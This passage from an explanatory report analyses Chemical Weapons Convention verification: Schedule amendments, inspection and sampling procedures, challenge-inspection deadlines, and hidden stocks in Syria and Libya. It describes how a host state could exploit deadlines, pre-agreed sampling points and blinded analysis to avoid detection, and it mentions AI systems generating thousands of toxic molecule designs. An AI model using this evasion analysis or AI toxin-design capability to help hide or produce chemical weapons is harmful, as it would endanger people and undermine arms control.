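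5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

An unopposed proposal should take effect in about a year, with 90 days for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before the change applies. Members can move faster, as they did in 1999 when they relaxed the rules for sending saxitoxin abroad for medical tests. The sending and receiving members must normally give the OPCW 30 days' notice before transferring any Schedule 1 chemical, but for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin they may now give notice at the time of the transfer. The United Nations circulated that change on 8 October and it took effect on 31 October.

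Adding the Novichoks to the Schedules took longer. British prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the Salisbury attack, and Russia was among the countries that proposed changes to the Schedules. The Director-General's evaluation of Russia's proposals is dated 29 January 2019 (OPCW, 2020). He had 60 days to evaluate them, so if he met that deadline, he received them no earlier than 30 November 2018, almost nine months after the attack.

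Later in 2019, the members agreed to add Novichoks and another group of nerve agents, the carbamates. Costanzi notes that this was the first change to the Schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. The change came into force on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Changes normally take effect 180 days after the Director-General announces them, so the announcement came at about 10 December 2019. The members therefore took roughly 21 months to agree, and the new rules applied about six months later.

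Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal throughout those 27 months. From June 2020, governments also had to declare facilities that made the listed Novichoks, count those chemicals towards the 1-tonne limit and report transfers in advance. The change also affected inspections of ordinary factories. At Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites, inspections specifically aim to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and inspectors may take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Before the change, that aim did not cover Novichoks.

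By listing whole families of related chemicals, the Schedules can cover some new agents before anyone makes them. Two of the new Schedule 1 entries cover families of Novichoks, including members that nobody may ever have made, and a third covers a single chemical. But Costanzi wrote in 2023 that some Novichoks, and some precursors for Novichoks and carbamates, were still unlisted. He proposed replacing some single-chemical entries with families and narrowing families that include harmless products. The Schedules contain very few toxins and only one chemical that acts mainly on the central nervous system, BZ.

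Those gaps matter less when someone has already used a chemical to harm people. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a frog and not listed on any Schedule. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) repeats his reply to them that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. Investigators who have a sample and a victim therefore don't need a list, but routine inspectors have neither and at most sites are looking for the chemicals on Schedule 1.

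### Chemistry with artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence could widen the gap between what the treaty bans and what it lists. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* describes a demonstration in which researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used a drug-discovery system to look for harmful molecules. In six hours, the system designed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them new. An amendment procedure that takes a year or more could not keep up by listing such molecules one at a time.

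The article goes too far when it describes new toxic chemicals as beyond the scope of the CWC. They would be outside the Schedules, but the general purpose criterion would still cover them. The 40,000 chemicals were also only designs, and anyone who wanted to use one would still need materials, equipment and the skill to produce it. Declarations and inspections are meant to detect those physical steps.

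The article's other concern, which is more serious for the inspection system, is that AI could suggest ways to make toxic chemicals without the precursors governments now control. If that proved practical, it would weaken the best argument for inspecting adaptable plants lightly, which is that they would need listed ingredients to make such chemicals. The article is an opinion piece and does not test how often such suggestions would work in a laboratory.

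In December 2024 the Director-General of the OPCW, Fernando Arias, set up a temporary working group on AI under the Scientific Advisory Board, which advises him on developments in science. By March 2026 the group had published a report covering automated and remotely operated laboratories, data reliability, the prediction of molecular properties, AI governance, and simulation and training. The board had not yet formally adopted the report and Arias had not endorsed it, so at that point its findings were a basis for discussion among the members, not official advice.

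Modern Diplomacy cites a 2025 report on AI by the Scientific Advisory Board for the view that the technology can also speed up research and help states comply with the treaty. The article itself suggests that National Authorities could use AI to search industrial production data for unusual patterns and to check companies' declarations. This seems most promising for Schedule 2, where companies report amounts, purposes and customers. For a site that makes unlisted chemicals, a program would have little more than an address, a line on its main activities and a production range such as "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes".

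## What happens in a chemical inspection, and how are secrets protected?

A company that uses Schedule 2 chemicals gets at least 48 hours' notice before OPCW inspectors arrive. Makers of Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals get at least 120 hours, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms. These inspections are routine and do not imply suspicion.

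If the OPCW picks a British plant that uses a Schedule 2 precursor, the National Authority telephones the company as soon as it hears. It also assembles an escort team, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. Two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples, fly to one of six designated airports. There the escorts read the mandate, which sets out what the inspectors may check, and compare the inspectors' equipment with an approved list. The equipment travels in sealed bags so that any tampering would show. Britain then has 12 hours to get the inspectors to the plant.

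Under the usual mandate, inspectors check that the site matches its declaration, that it has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting listed chemicals to a banned purpose.

### From the briefing to the final report

The company first briefs the inspectors, which may take up to three hours but usually takes one. Its staff explain the site's history and layout, what it makes and where, and how they calculated the figures in the declaration. The inspectors need this briefing because they arrive knowing little about the manufacturing processes, which companies do not have to declare. They may then tour the site before agreeing with the company and the escorts on a plan that lists the areas they want to see.

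The company gives the briefing, so the inspectors need ways to check it. According to a guide from India's NACWC, inspectors have unimpeded access to the site, within the limits of their mandate and any agreement covering the plant, and may question staff and examine records. At a Schedule 2 plant, the treaty entitles them to the records that show whether any of the declared chemical has gone missing. At Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants, they see records only if the host agrees that it would help.

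Inspectors can use the records to calculate how much of a chemical a plant should have. If the plant started the year with 4 tonnes of a precursor, bought 20 and used 19, it should have 5 tonnes left. If the inspectors find only 4.5 tonnes, the company has to account for the other half tonne, perhaps with records of waste or spillage. Inspectors cannot use this calculation to detect a purchase that the company left out of its books unless they also have the seller's figures.

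Inspections can last up to 96 hours at Schedule 2 sites and 24 hours at Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites. Inspections of Schedule 1 facilities have no time limit. The inspectors then have up to 24 more hours to write up their preliminary findings and review them with the hosts. Under the treaty's general inspection rules, they complete a final report within ten days, and the inspected state can attach its comments.

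The inspectors' report contains facts relevant to compliance and describes how well the host state cooperated. The inspectors do not rule on whether the state has broken the treaty. If something remains unclear, the Director-General asks the state to explain. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, or the facts suggest a violation, the Director-General informs the Executive Council. A good report therefore means that the inspectors found the declared work consistent with the declaration and saw no sign of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals where they looked.

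### Protecting a company's secrets

Companies worry that inspectors, who come from many countries, could learn a recipe or a customer list and pass it to a competitor. The treaty's negotiators tried to reassure companies by making them answer first to their own national authority. Perry Robinson argues that, under this arrangement, the risk to trade secrets was no different from the risk companies already accepted in other dealings with government.

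The OPCW and the government can also sign a facility agreement for a particular plant, which sets out where inspectors may go and how they will work. Such agreements are normal for Schedule 2 plants, but a Schedule 3 plant gets one only if its government asks. A 2006 US Commerce Department bulletin on OPCW sampling says that inspectors will take samples at the points named in the agreement. This protects sensitive parts of the process, but a dishonest owner would also know in advance which pipes to keep clean.

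The rules on confidential information are in a separate annex, which has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. OPCW staff must sign secrecy agreements that last throughout their employment and for five years afterwards. At the plant, inspectors work in a room that they lock and seal whenever they leave, and the British guide asks companies to provide a shredder.

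Managed access is a set of rules that let a host shield things too sensitive for inspectors to see while still showing that it complies. The fullest version is in the treaty's rules for challenge inspections, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. A host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and in exceptional cases let only one inspector into an area. It may not use these measures to hide a violation, and it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has shielded is innocent. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

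The host may also limit how many buildings or rooms the inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. This works better when there is more to hide. Suppose a site has 40 similar rooms and the inspectors pick 10 at random. If a weapons programme occupies one room, they have a 25% chance of picking it. If it occupies four, they have a 70% chance of picking at least one. The method is therefore much better at finding a production line than a single laboratory, though the inspectors still have to recognise what they see.

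### What blinded analysis hides and what it can miss

A chemical sample can reveal more about a factory than a tour, so companies are especially wary of sampling. Under the treaty, inspectors "shall" take samples at Schedule 2 plants and "may" do so at Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants, to check for undeclared listed chemicals. In the first nine years, before an 18-month trial began in July 2006, inspectors sampled at Schedule 2 plants only a few times, at the host's request, and never at the other two kinds of plant, according to the US bulletin.

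*Chemical Analysis in Verification*, a presentation by Gregg, then head of the OPCW's laboratory, lists the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer as the main tool on site. The first half of the machine vaporises a sample and sends it through a long, thin tube, where the ingredients separate because they travel at different speeds. The second half breaks each ingredient into charged fragments and measures their masses. Software can then identify the ingredient by comparing its pattern of masses with those in a library.

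The OPCW's software compares the patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the ones the inspectors are looking for, whereas an ordinary laboratory would try to identify everything in the sample. In 2006 the software counted a chemical as identified if its pattern scored above 80% for similarity. This score measures how alike two patterns are, not how likely the chemical is to be present. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* explains that inspectors are also not allowed to use the large commercial libraries when they run the equipment in "restricted" mode.

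This "blinded" analysis hides the solvents, catalysts and by-products that might reveal how a company makes its product. But the software filters the data only after the instrument has measured the whole sample and the computer has stored the results, so the stored data need protection too.

The same filter can hide a weapon. If a state invents a nerve agent that is missing from the library, the machine will record its pattern, but the inspectors will see nothing on the screen and will not know to ask about it. The treaty already bans the new agent, but a blinded search can find it only after chemists have added it to the library. They are still adding entries. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists a report on the 62nd meeting, in September 2026, of the group that checks new entries.

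Some limits would remain with the filter switched off. Large protein toxins such as ricin do not vaporise, so this kind of machine cannot find them. The portable version that the bulletin describes detects listed chemicals down to between 1 and 10 parts per million, or 1 to 10 grams per tonne of material. The machine also shows whether a chemical is present but not how much there is, so a trace from an accidental side reaction may look the same as a trace from a production run.

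Blinding is still reasonable for routine visits, because few companies would welcome inspectors who could learn their recipes. It is harder to defend in a challenge inspection, where another government has made a specific accusation. There too, the treaty lets the host restrict analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. A state accused of making an unscheduled poison could therefore insist on a test that cannot detect it. The host would then have to clear up the suspicion in some other way, but the treaty does not specify how.

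### Eight portions and two laboratories

If the machine finds a nerve agent precursor in a paint factory, the company will suspect a mistake and the accusers will suspect a cover-up. The sampling procedure is designed to settle such arguments. Where possible, the plant's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors then divide it into eight portions, so that anyone who disputes a result can test another portion of the same material. They use two for analysis on site and keep four in case a laboratory elsewhere has to repeat the work. The host government keeps one, and the host and the inspectors hold the last one jointly.

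The inspectors also test their own equipment. They run pure solvent through the machine to check for contamination left from earlier work, and at the start and end of each day they run a mixture whose contents they know. If the machine does not correctly identify the known mixture, the inspectors cannot rely on it to show that a nerve agent is absent.

If on-site analysis leaves a doubt, the treaty requires the OPCW to send portions of the sample to at least two designated laboratories. These laboratories keep their status by passing regular proficiency tests, as a UN paper reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. In each test, a laboratory has to identify chemicals in samples from the OPCW without being told what they are. After each round, the OPCW revises its lists of designated laboratories, one for environmental samples, such as soil, and another for biomedical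 samples, such as blood. Toxins are a weaker area, and in October 2026 Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office backed a draft decision to create a laboratory network for them.

A second laboratory is useful because it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. It doesn't protect against errors that affect both, such as contamination of the sample before it was divided. It also doesn't help much if other countries distrust both laboratories, which could happen with samples from the United States. US law forbids sending samples from American plants to other countries for analysis. In 2006 the country had two designated laboratories, one belonging to the Army and the other at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Both would have analyzed a suspicious sample from an American factory, so Russia or China would have had to accept the findings of two US government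 laboratories.

### The clock of a challenge inspection

A member that suspects a violation sends its request for a challenge inspection to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The request includes the name of the country, the treaty rule it is suspected of breaking, and the information behind the suspicion. The member can withhold the exact location until shortly before the host has to know.

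The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Article IX, as reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires a vote of three-quarters of all the Council's members and bars both the accuser and the accused from taking part. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and no single country has a veto. If there are not 31 votes to stop the inspection when the 12 hours run out, it goes ahead.

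The remaining deadlines run from the moment the team lands.

| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours or more before landing | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter |
| 108 | The team gets inside |
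| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Much of that time goes to deciding where the site's boundary lies. The accuser draws a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area. The two sides may then negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site, and if they fail to agree, the host's line becomes final. The host has 36 hours to bring the team there, so access can take 108 hours in total. The inspection itself may then last 84 hours. Access to declared sites is quicker because their boundaries are already on record and the host has to bring the team there within 24 hours.

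A host that uses every deadline can therefore keep inspectors out for at least 120 hours (five days) after it learns which site they want to see. It cannot simply empty the site in that time, because once the inspectors arrive they can photograph traffic, inspect departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. But they may not search people or the private cars they leave in. A truck could also leave unrecorded in the first 24 hours, because the host can have 12 hours' notice before the team lands and another 12 before anyone has to record the traffic.

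These rules are better suited to finding a production plant than a few flasks and a laptop, because a plant is hard to dismantle in five days and may leave residues in soil and drains.

The accuser may send an observer if the host agrees. The final report must record any refusal and assess how much access the host gave. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the accuser may have to pay towards the cost of the inspection.

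### No request since 1997

Nobody has ever used this procedure. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that between 1997 and July 2025 no member requested a challenge inspection or an "investigation of alleged use", the treaty's matching procedure for chemical attacks. There is no sign of a request since then, and members pursued the disputes of late 2026 in other ways. In November, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia accuses Ukraine in turn, and Fenin's article in the newspaper Izvestia, *Следствие везли* (2026), reported that Moscow was counting on a visit by OPCW experts in 2027.

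In May 2025, 13 inspectors rehearsed such missions with live chemical agents in Slovakia. Many governments have been slower to prepare. By the end of that month, 51 members had not designated the airports or other points of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not supplied information on which radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously delay a mission. But they are unlikely to explain 28 years without a request, since missing information about radio frequencies would probably not deter a government that badly wanted an inspection.

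### Why has nobody asked?

Small countries that depend on the state they suspect may hold back because they fear the political consequences of accusing it. This common explanation cannot account for Britain's restraint, because Britain has already faced those consequences. It has called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty in front of the other members, and has accused it of poisonings with Novichok and epibatidine and of chemical attacks in Ukraine.

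A request for a challenge inspection has to identify a site, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second, whereas a British minister can accuse Russia of having a secret programme without saying where it is. The request could reveal to Russia which building British intelligence has been watching, and perhaps how. The inspectors may also find an empty room if the intelligence is a year old.

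Fear of retaliation is plausible too, because the accused state could respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites at 12 hours' notice. The evidence for this is thin. Britain and some other members have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW, so they have rehearsed protecting their secrets. But a rehearsal with friendly inspectors is less worrying than a real inspection requested by Russia, and only the governments' own papers could show how much this fear has influenced them.

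An example with invented figures shows why an accusing government may fear a clean result. Suppose the government is 80% sure that a site is making nerve agent. After five days of delay and with some rooms closed, an inspection would find proof at a guilty site 30% of the time and never at an innocent one. Out of 100 such cases, 80 sites are guilty, and the inspectors miss 56 of them. The 20 innocent sites also come out clean, so 56 of the 76 clean results, or 74%, are wrong. A clean result should therefore lower the accuser's confidence only from 80% to 74%, but the accused can now show the world a report by international inspectors who found no violation.

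If the inspection caught 90% of guilty sites, only 8 would escape, and a clean result would be informative, lowering the chance of guilt from 80% to 29%. A government's reluctance to request an inspection may therefore reflect a reasonable judgment about how much it would find under managed access, and not just timidity.

A powerful ally can also protect a violator. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power supports the suspect, and they want AI inspections that would not depend on an accuser. Syria fits this pattern, since Russia supported Assad. Greengarden (2020) discussed requesting an inspection there in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, after a chemical attack killed about 43 people in Douma in April 2018.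 But a great power would need 30 other votes to stop the inspection. Its protection matters more afterwards, when the Council decides how to respond to the findings and may refer a grave case to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A government has less reason to request an inspection if it expects the violator to go unpunished.

The best-supported explanation is that members found gentler procedures. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists informal clarifications, technical assistance missions and Council decisions that set specific targets for a state. The OPCW points out that the formal procedures date from a different political climate, and that members have since asked it for other kinds of missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain.

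In a technical assistance visit, a government invites the OPCW to its own territory, for example to confirm which chemical poisoned someone there. The government does not need the suspect's cooperation and does not have to reveal intelligence about a secret site. If Britain wants to show that a Novichok was used in Salisbury, such a visit is a better tool than inspecting the suspect's sites, but it cannot show who made the poison or whether they have more.

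A member that doubts another state's compliance can send it a formal request for clarification, which the state must answer within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the member can have the Council seek more information and call in experts to examine it, or can seek a special session. But the suspected state writes the answers, and it can also send requests. After Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, Russia used the clarification article to demand information from Germany, where doctors had treated him. Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics, reports that Germany called this a misuse of the article, which concerns doubts about compliance, and said that its privacy law protected Navalny's medical records. The website also raised the possibility of a challenge inspection in Russia, but nobody requested one.

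So the gentler procedures have replaced challenge inspections only for finding out what happened in a place whose government wants to know. They do not give inspectors access to an undeclared site in a country that refuses. The OPCW cannot solve this problem itself because, as its Director-General reminded the Council in October 2025, its staff cannot start any investigation and only members can act on credible allegations (OPCW, 2025).

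### Can an unused right deter?

Perry Robinson described the challenge inspection in 1998 as a threat meant to deter states from using undeclared sites. On this view, the absence of requests is not a failure, because a government that knows inspectors could arrive at any building within days may decide that a secret factory isn't worth the risk. But in the treaty's early years, some officials and analysts worried that a right to inspect that nobody used would stop deterring states.

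The lack of requests fits both explanations, because there would be none whether the threat had worked or governments had given up on it. But if members had been making requests at random, at an average of one every ten years, a gap of 29 and a half years would occur only about 5% of the time. A cheating government that went by the record alone would therefore put the chance of a request against any member at no more than about 10% a year, and the chance of one against itself at far less. It might still worry that the chance would rise sharply if a rival's intelligence service found the site.

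Better evidence would have to come from inside governments. Minutes of a meeting where officials dropped or moved a weapons project for fear of a challenge inspection would be strong evidence, as would testimony from a defector who attended such a meeting. It would be weaker evidence if a state declared or closed a doubtful site soon after joining the treaty, before anyone had accused it. The practice inspections show that Britain and others take the possibility of a challenge inspection seriously, but even governments that comply with the treaty would prepare for one to protect their secrets.

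Syria kept undeclared munitions even though any treaty member could have asked to inspect the places where it stored them, so the threat of inspection did not deter Assad enough to make him give them up. One failure does not show that the threat never works, since a government at war and protected by Russia may be the hardest kind to deter. But there is still no documented case of the threat working elsewhere.

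## What did chemical inspections miss, and how did it come to light?

Syria joined the CWC on 14 September 2013, under threat of American air strikes. Three weeks earlier, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin had hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, gives an estimate of 1,400 dead. Assad's government blamed the rebels. A UN team, working under the Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating such attacks, confirmed the use of sarin but had no authority to say who had fired the rockets.

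Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Ships carried them abroad in the first half of 2014. An American vessel neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list. By then, the inspectors doubted that the list was complete.

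### Nineteen open issues

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme against documents, samples and interviews. The team raised 26 issues over the years, and Syria resolved seven of them. The other 19 involved "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria may have left out or that nobody had verified.

Diplomats said in 2015 that inspectors had found traces of sarin and another nerve agent, VX, at a military research site where Syria had declared no such work. Syria also claimed to have turned about 2,000 chemical bomb casings into conventional bombs, but the inspectors could not confirm this. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, but gaps remained.

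Discrepancies like these can show that a declaration is wrong without showing where the missing items are. A trace in a laboratory drain proves that somebody once handled nerve agent there, but the rest of the agent may be anywhere in the country. The team needed to visit more places and question more people, and it could do neither without the cooperation of the government it was investigating. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the visits stalled. The United Arab Emirates argued in the Security Council that the work should go ahead even without particular specialists, according to a UN summary of the debate. That would have restarted the visits but let Syria choose who inspected it.

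The best evidence of a hidden stock came from the victims of later attacks. Assad's forces used sarin in 2017, three years after the last declared chemicals left the country, so Syria must have held some back or made more. The many chlorine attacks are much weaker evidence, because chlorine is widely available.

### From the chemical to the attacker

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in Syria in 2014, could establish only whether an attack had involved a toxic chemical. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's vote, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify the attackers. By October 2017 the Mechanism had blamed Assad's forces for three chlorine attacks and a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks. Its analysts concluded that the sarin used in Khan Shaykhun was most likely made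 with an ingredient from Syria's original stock, which suggests that Syria had kept some of it back.

In October and November 2017, Russia vetoed three draft Security Council resolutions to renew the mechanism's mandate, which then expired. Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples whose handling they could not fully check. The investigators had stayed away because of the danger. Their absence was a reason to treat that one finding with caution, but the vetoes ended the mechanism's work on every other attack as well.

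Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW's member states, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this usurped the Security Council's role. The new Investigation and Identification Team took up cases that the joint mechanism had not reported on, if the OPCW had already found that chemical weapons use was at least likely.

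The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Latamenah in March 2017. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), the report found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports naming the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

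"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, but the conclusion was stronger than that phrase suggests because the rebels had no aircraft. Once investigators had shown that a bomb fell from a plane or helicopter, there were very few possible suspects. Syria and Russia still rejected the findings. In January 2026 Russia's delegate was still accusing the OPCW of fabricating evidence and using "mock witnesses", according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

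### The 2021 suspension

The Latamenah report led to the first suspension of an OPCW member's rights. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Latamenah
- declare every chemical weapon it still had
- resolve all the open issues in its original declaration

Syria did none of them. On 21 April 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of its rights, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria could no longer vote at the OPCW, hold office there or stand for the Executive Council. The decision needed a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, and got 85%.

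The OPCW can impose little else by itself. It can recommend collective measures to its members or refer a grave case to the Security Council. Russia and China had already vetoed a Council resolution in February 2017 that would have imposed sanctions over Syria's chemical attacks. Acting outside the treaty, the United States punished two of the attacks with air strikes.

Losing Syria's vote in The Hague seems to have mattered little to Assad. When rebels overthrew him in December 2024, more than three and a half years after the suspension, Syria still had not met any of the three demands.

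### What the new government opened

OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others. If all of those proved relevant, the declared locations would be about a fifth of the programme's sites.

By late May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared under the treaty. At the same rate, 100 suspected sites would include up to 20 that Syria should have declared. This estimate is rough, because inspectors went first to the sites that looked most important and that they could reach.

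Samples taken from decaying buried barrels during the early visits contained two chemical warfare agents. The Syrian authorities also handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026. But even though the government wanted to help, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after somebody had reported them to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation. In March the OPCW pulled its staff out of the country for several weeks because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

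The large find came in May, at undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) gives Syria's count of 54 aerial bombs like those dropped on Latamenah and 25 ground-launched munitions like those fired at Ghouta. The find also included materials for making sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. The OPCW has confirmed only "dozens" of undeclared bombs and rockets, and reported that analysts were still examining the chemicals.

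In June Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria they had confirmed since 2014. Defence24 points out that these bombs were empty, so destroying them removed no nerve agent.

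The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that in early November inspectors also found what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

### What inspectors knew before Assad fell

While Syria's government was still hostile to them, inspectors established that its declaration was incomplete, that sarin remained available after 2014, and that the air force had used it. These conclusions mattered most for judging whether Syria had complied with the treaty, and the discoveries of 2026 supported them.

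Inspectors could not destroy the hidden material because they did not know where it was. They also did not know how much there was, and they still don't. If the 54 bombs came from the 2,000 casings that Syria claimed to have converted, they account for less than 3% of those casings.

According to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had been too quick to assign blame for the new finds. Some caution is reasonable, because Syrian teams took part in the search and the new government gains from exposing its predecessor. But the OPCW had listed gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014 and published the Latamenah findings four years before Assad fell, so the new authorities could not have shaped that earlier evidence to match what was found in 2026.

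There may never be a full account of Syria's chemical weapons. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he does not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration". Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after his fall. Those strikes may have kept weapons from armed groups, but they may also have destroyed evidence that inspectors needed to determine what had been there.

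### Did the suspension work after all?

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after meeting all three demands. In November 2025 the members instead let the Executive Council decide whether to restore them, "taking into account any progress made". The Council restored the rights on 9 July 2026. The draft decision had 66 co-sponsors, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). The Council cited a change in circumstances (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026), although most of the 26 issues were still open.

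The suspension therefore failed to change Assad's behaviour, and the members relaxed its terms for his successors. It may have influenced the new government, which wanted its rights back and corrected the declaration only weeks before the Council's decision. But that government had already been admitting inspectors for more than a year, and it had other reasons to cooperate, including foreign support and justice for the victims. Such a penalty probably works best on governments that already care about their standing at the OPCW, which are also the least likely to use chemical weapons against their own citizens.

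### Libya's hidden shells

Libya had gone through something similar on a smaller scale. Muammar Gaddafi renounced his weapons programmes in December 2003, and Libya joined the CWC early in 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent in bulk containers and more than 3,500 empty bombs, which it crushed within weeks while inspectors watched. It had destroyed about half the mustard agent when work stopped in early 2011, shortly before the uprising that overthrew Gaddafi.

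Later that year the new government told the OPCW about weapons that Gaddafi had not declared, and inspectors confirmed them in January 2012. They contained a little over a tonne of mustard agent, much of it in several hundred artillery shells. The hidden agent weighed only about 5% as much as the declared stock, but it had much more military value than its weight suggests, since an army can fire a filled shell at once, while agent in a bulk container first has to be loaded into a munition.

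Inspectors in Syria knew for a decade that something was missing from the country's declaration. Libya's declaration had caused no comparable public dispute, because Gaddafi had disclosed his programme voluntarily, admitted inspectors and started destroying what he declared. Inspectors worked at the declared sites for years and had little reason to look elsewhere. Gaddafi's cooperation, though real, was poor evidence that he had declared everything.

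In both Libya and Syria, a new government disclosed what inspectors had been unable to find. A verification system cannot rely on a change of government. These two cases don't show that every other state with declared weapons also hid some, since Gaddafi and Assad were dictators who joined the treaty under heavy pressure. But a hidden stock may stay hidden as long as the government survives, so the known cases are a minimum.

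### Russia after 2017

Russia declared nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than half of the world's declared total. The OPCW confirmed on 27 September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. The Novichok attack in Salisbury came less than six months later.

Governments have since accused Russia of several more violations. In each case, different bodies supplied the evidence identifying the chemical and the evidence identifying the attacker.

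| Case | Who identified the chemical | Who blames Russia | Russia's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury, 2018 | British laboratory, confirmed by the OPCW: a Novichok | Britain and its allies | Denies any role |
| Alexei Navalny, 2020 | German, French and Swedish laboratories, confirmed by the OPCW: a nerve agent of the Novichok type | Several Western governments | Denies it and says its doctors found no poison |
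| Navalny's death, 2024 | Five European governments: epibatidine | The same five governments | Denies it and attributed the death to natural causes |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Laboratories designated by the OPCW: the tear gas CS | Ukraine, Britain and others | Denies it and accuses Ukraine |

The OPCW has not named Russia as the attacker in any of these cases. Its technical assistance visits only identify chemicals. British police and prosecutors built the case against Russia for the Salisbury attack, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised it. Russia dismissed the British case from the start and proposed a joint investigation, which the OPCW's Executive Council voted down in April 2018.

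The Salisbury attackers carried their Novichok in a perfume bottle, and its contents later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Inspectors could not find so small an amount by counting stockpiles, so the attack does not show that the OPCW miscounted the Russian stock. A large hidden programme would be a more serious failure of verification, but no inspector has established that Russia has one.

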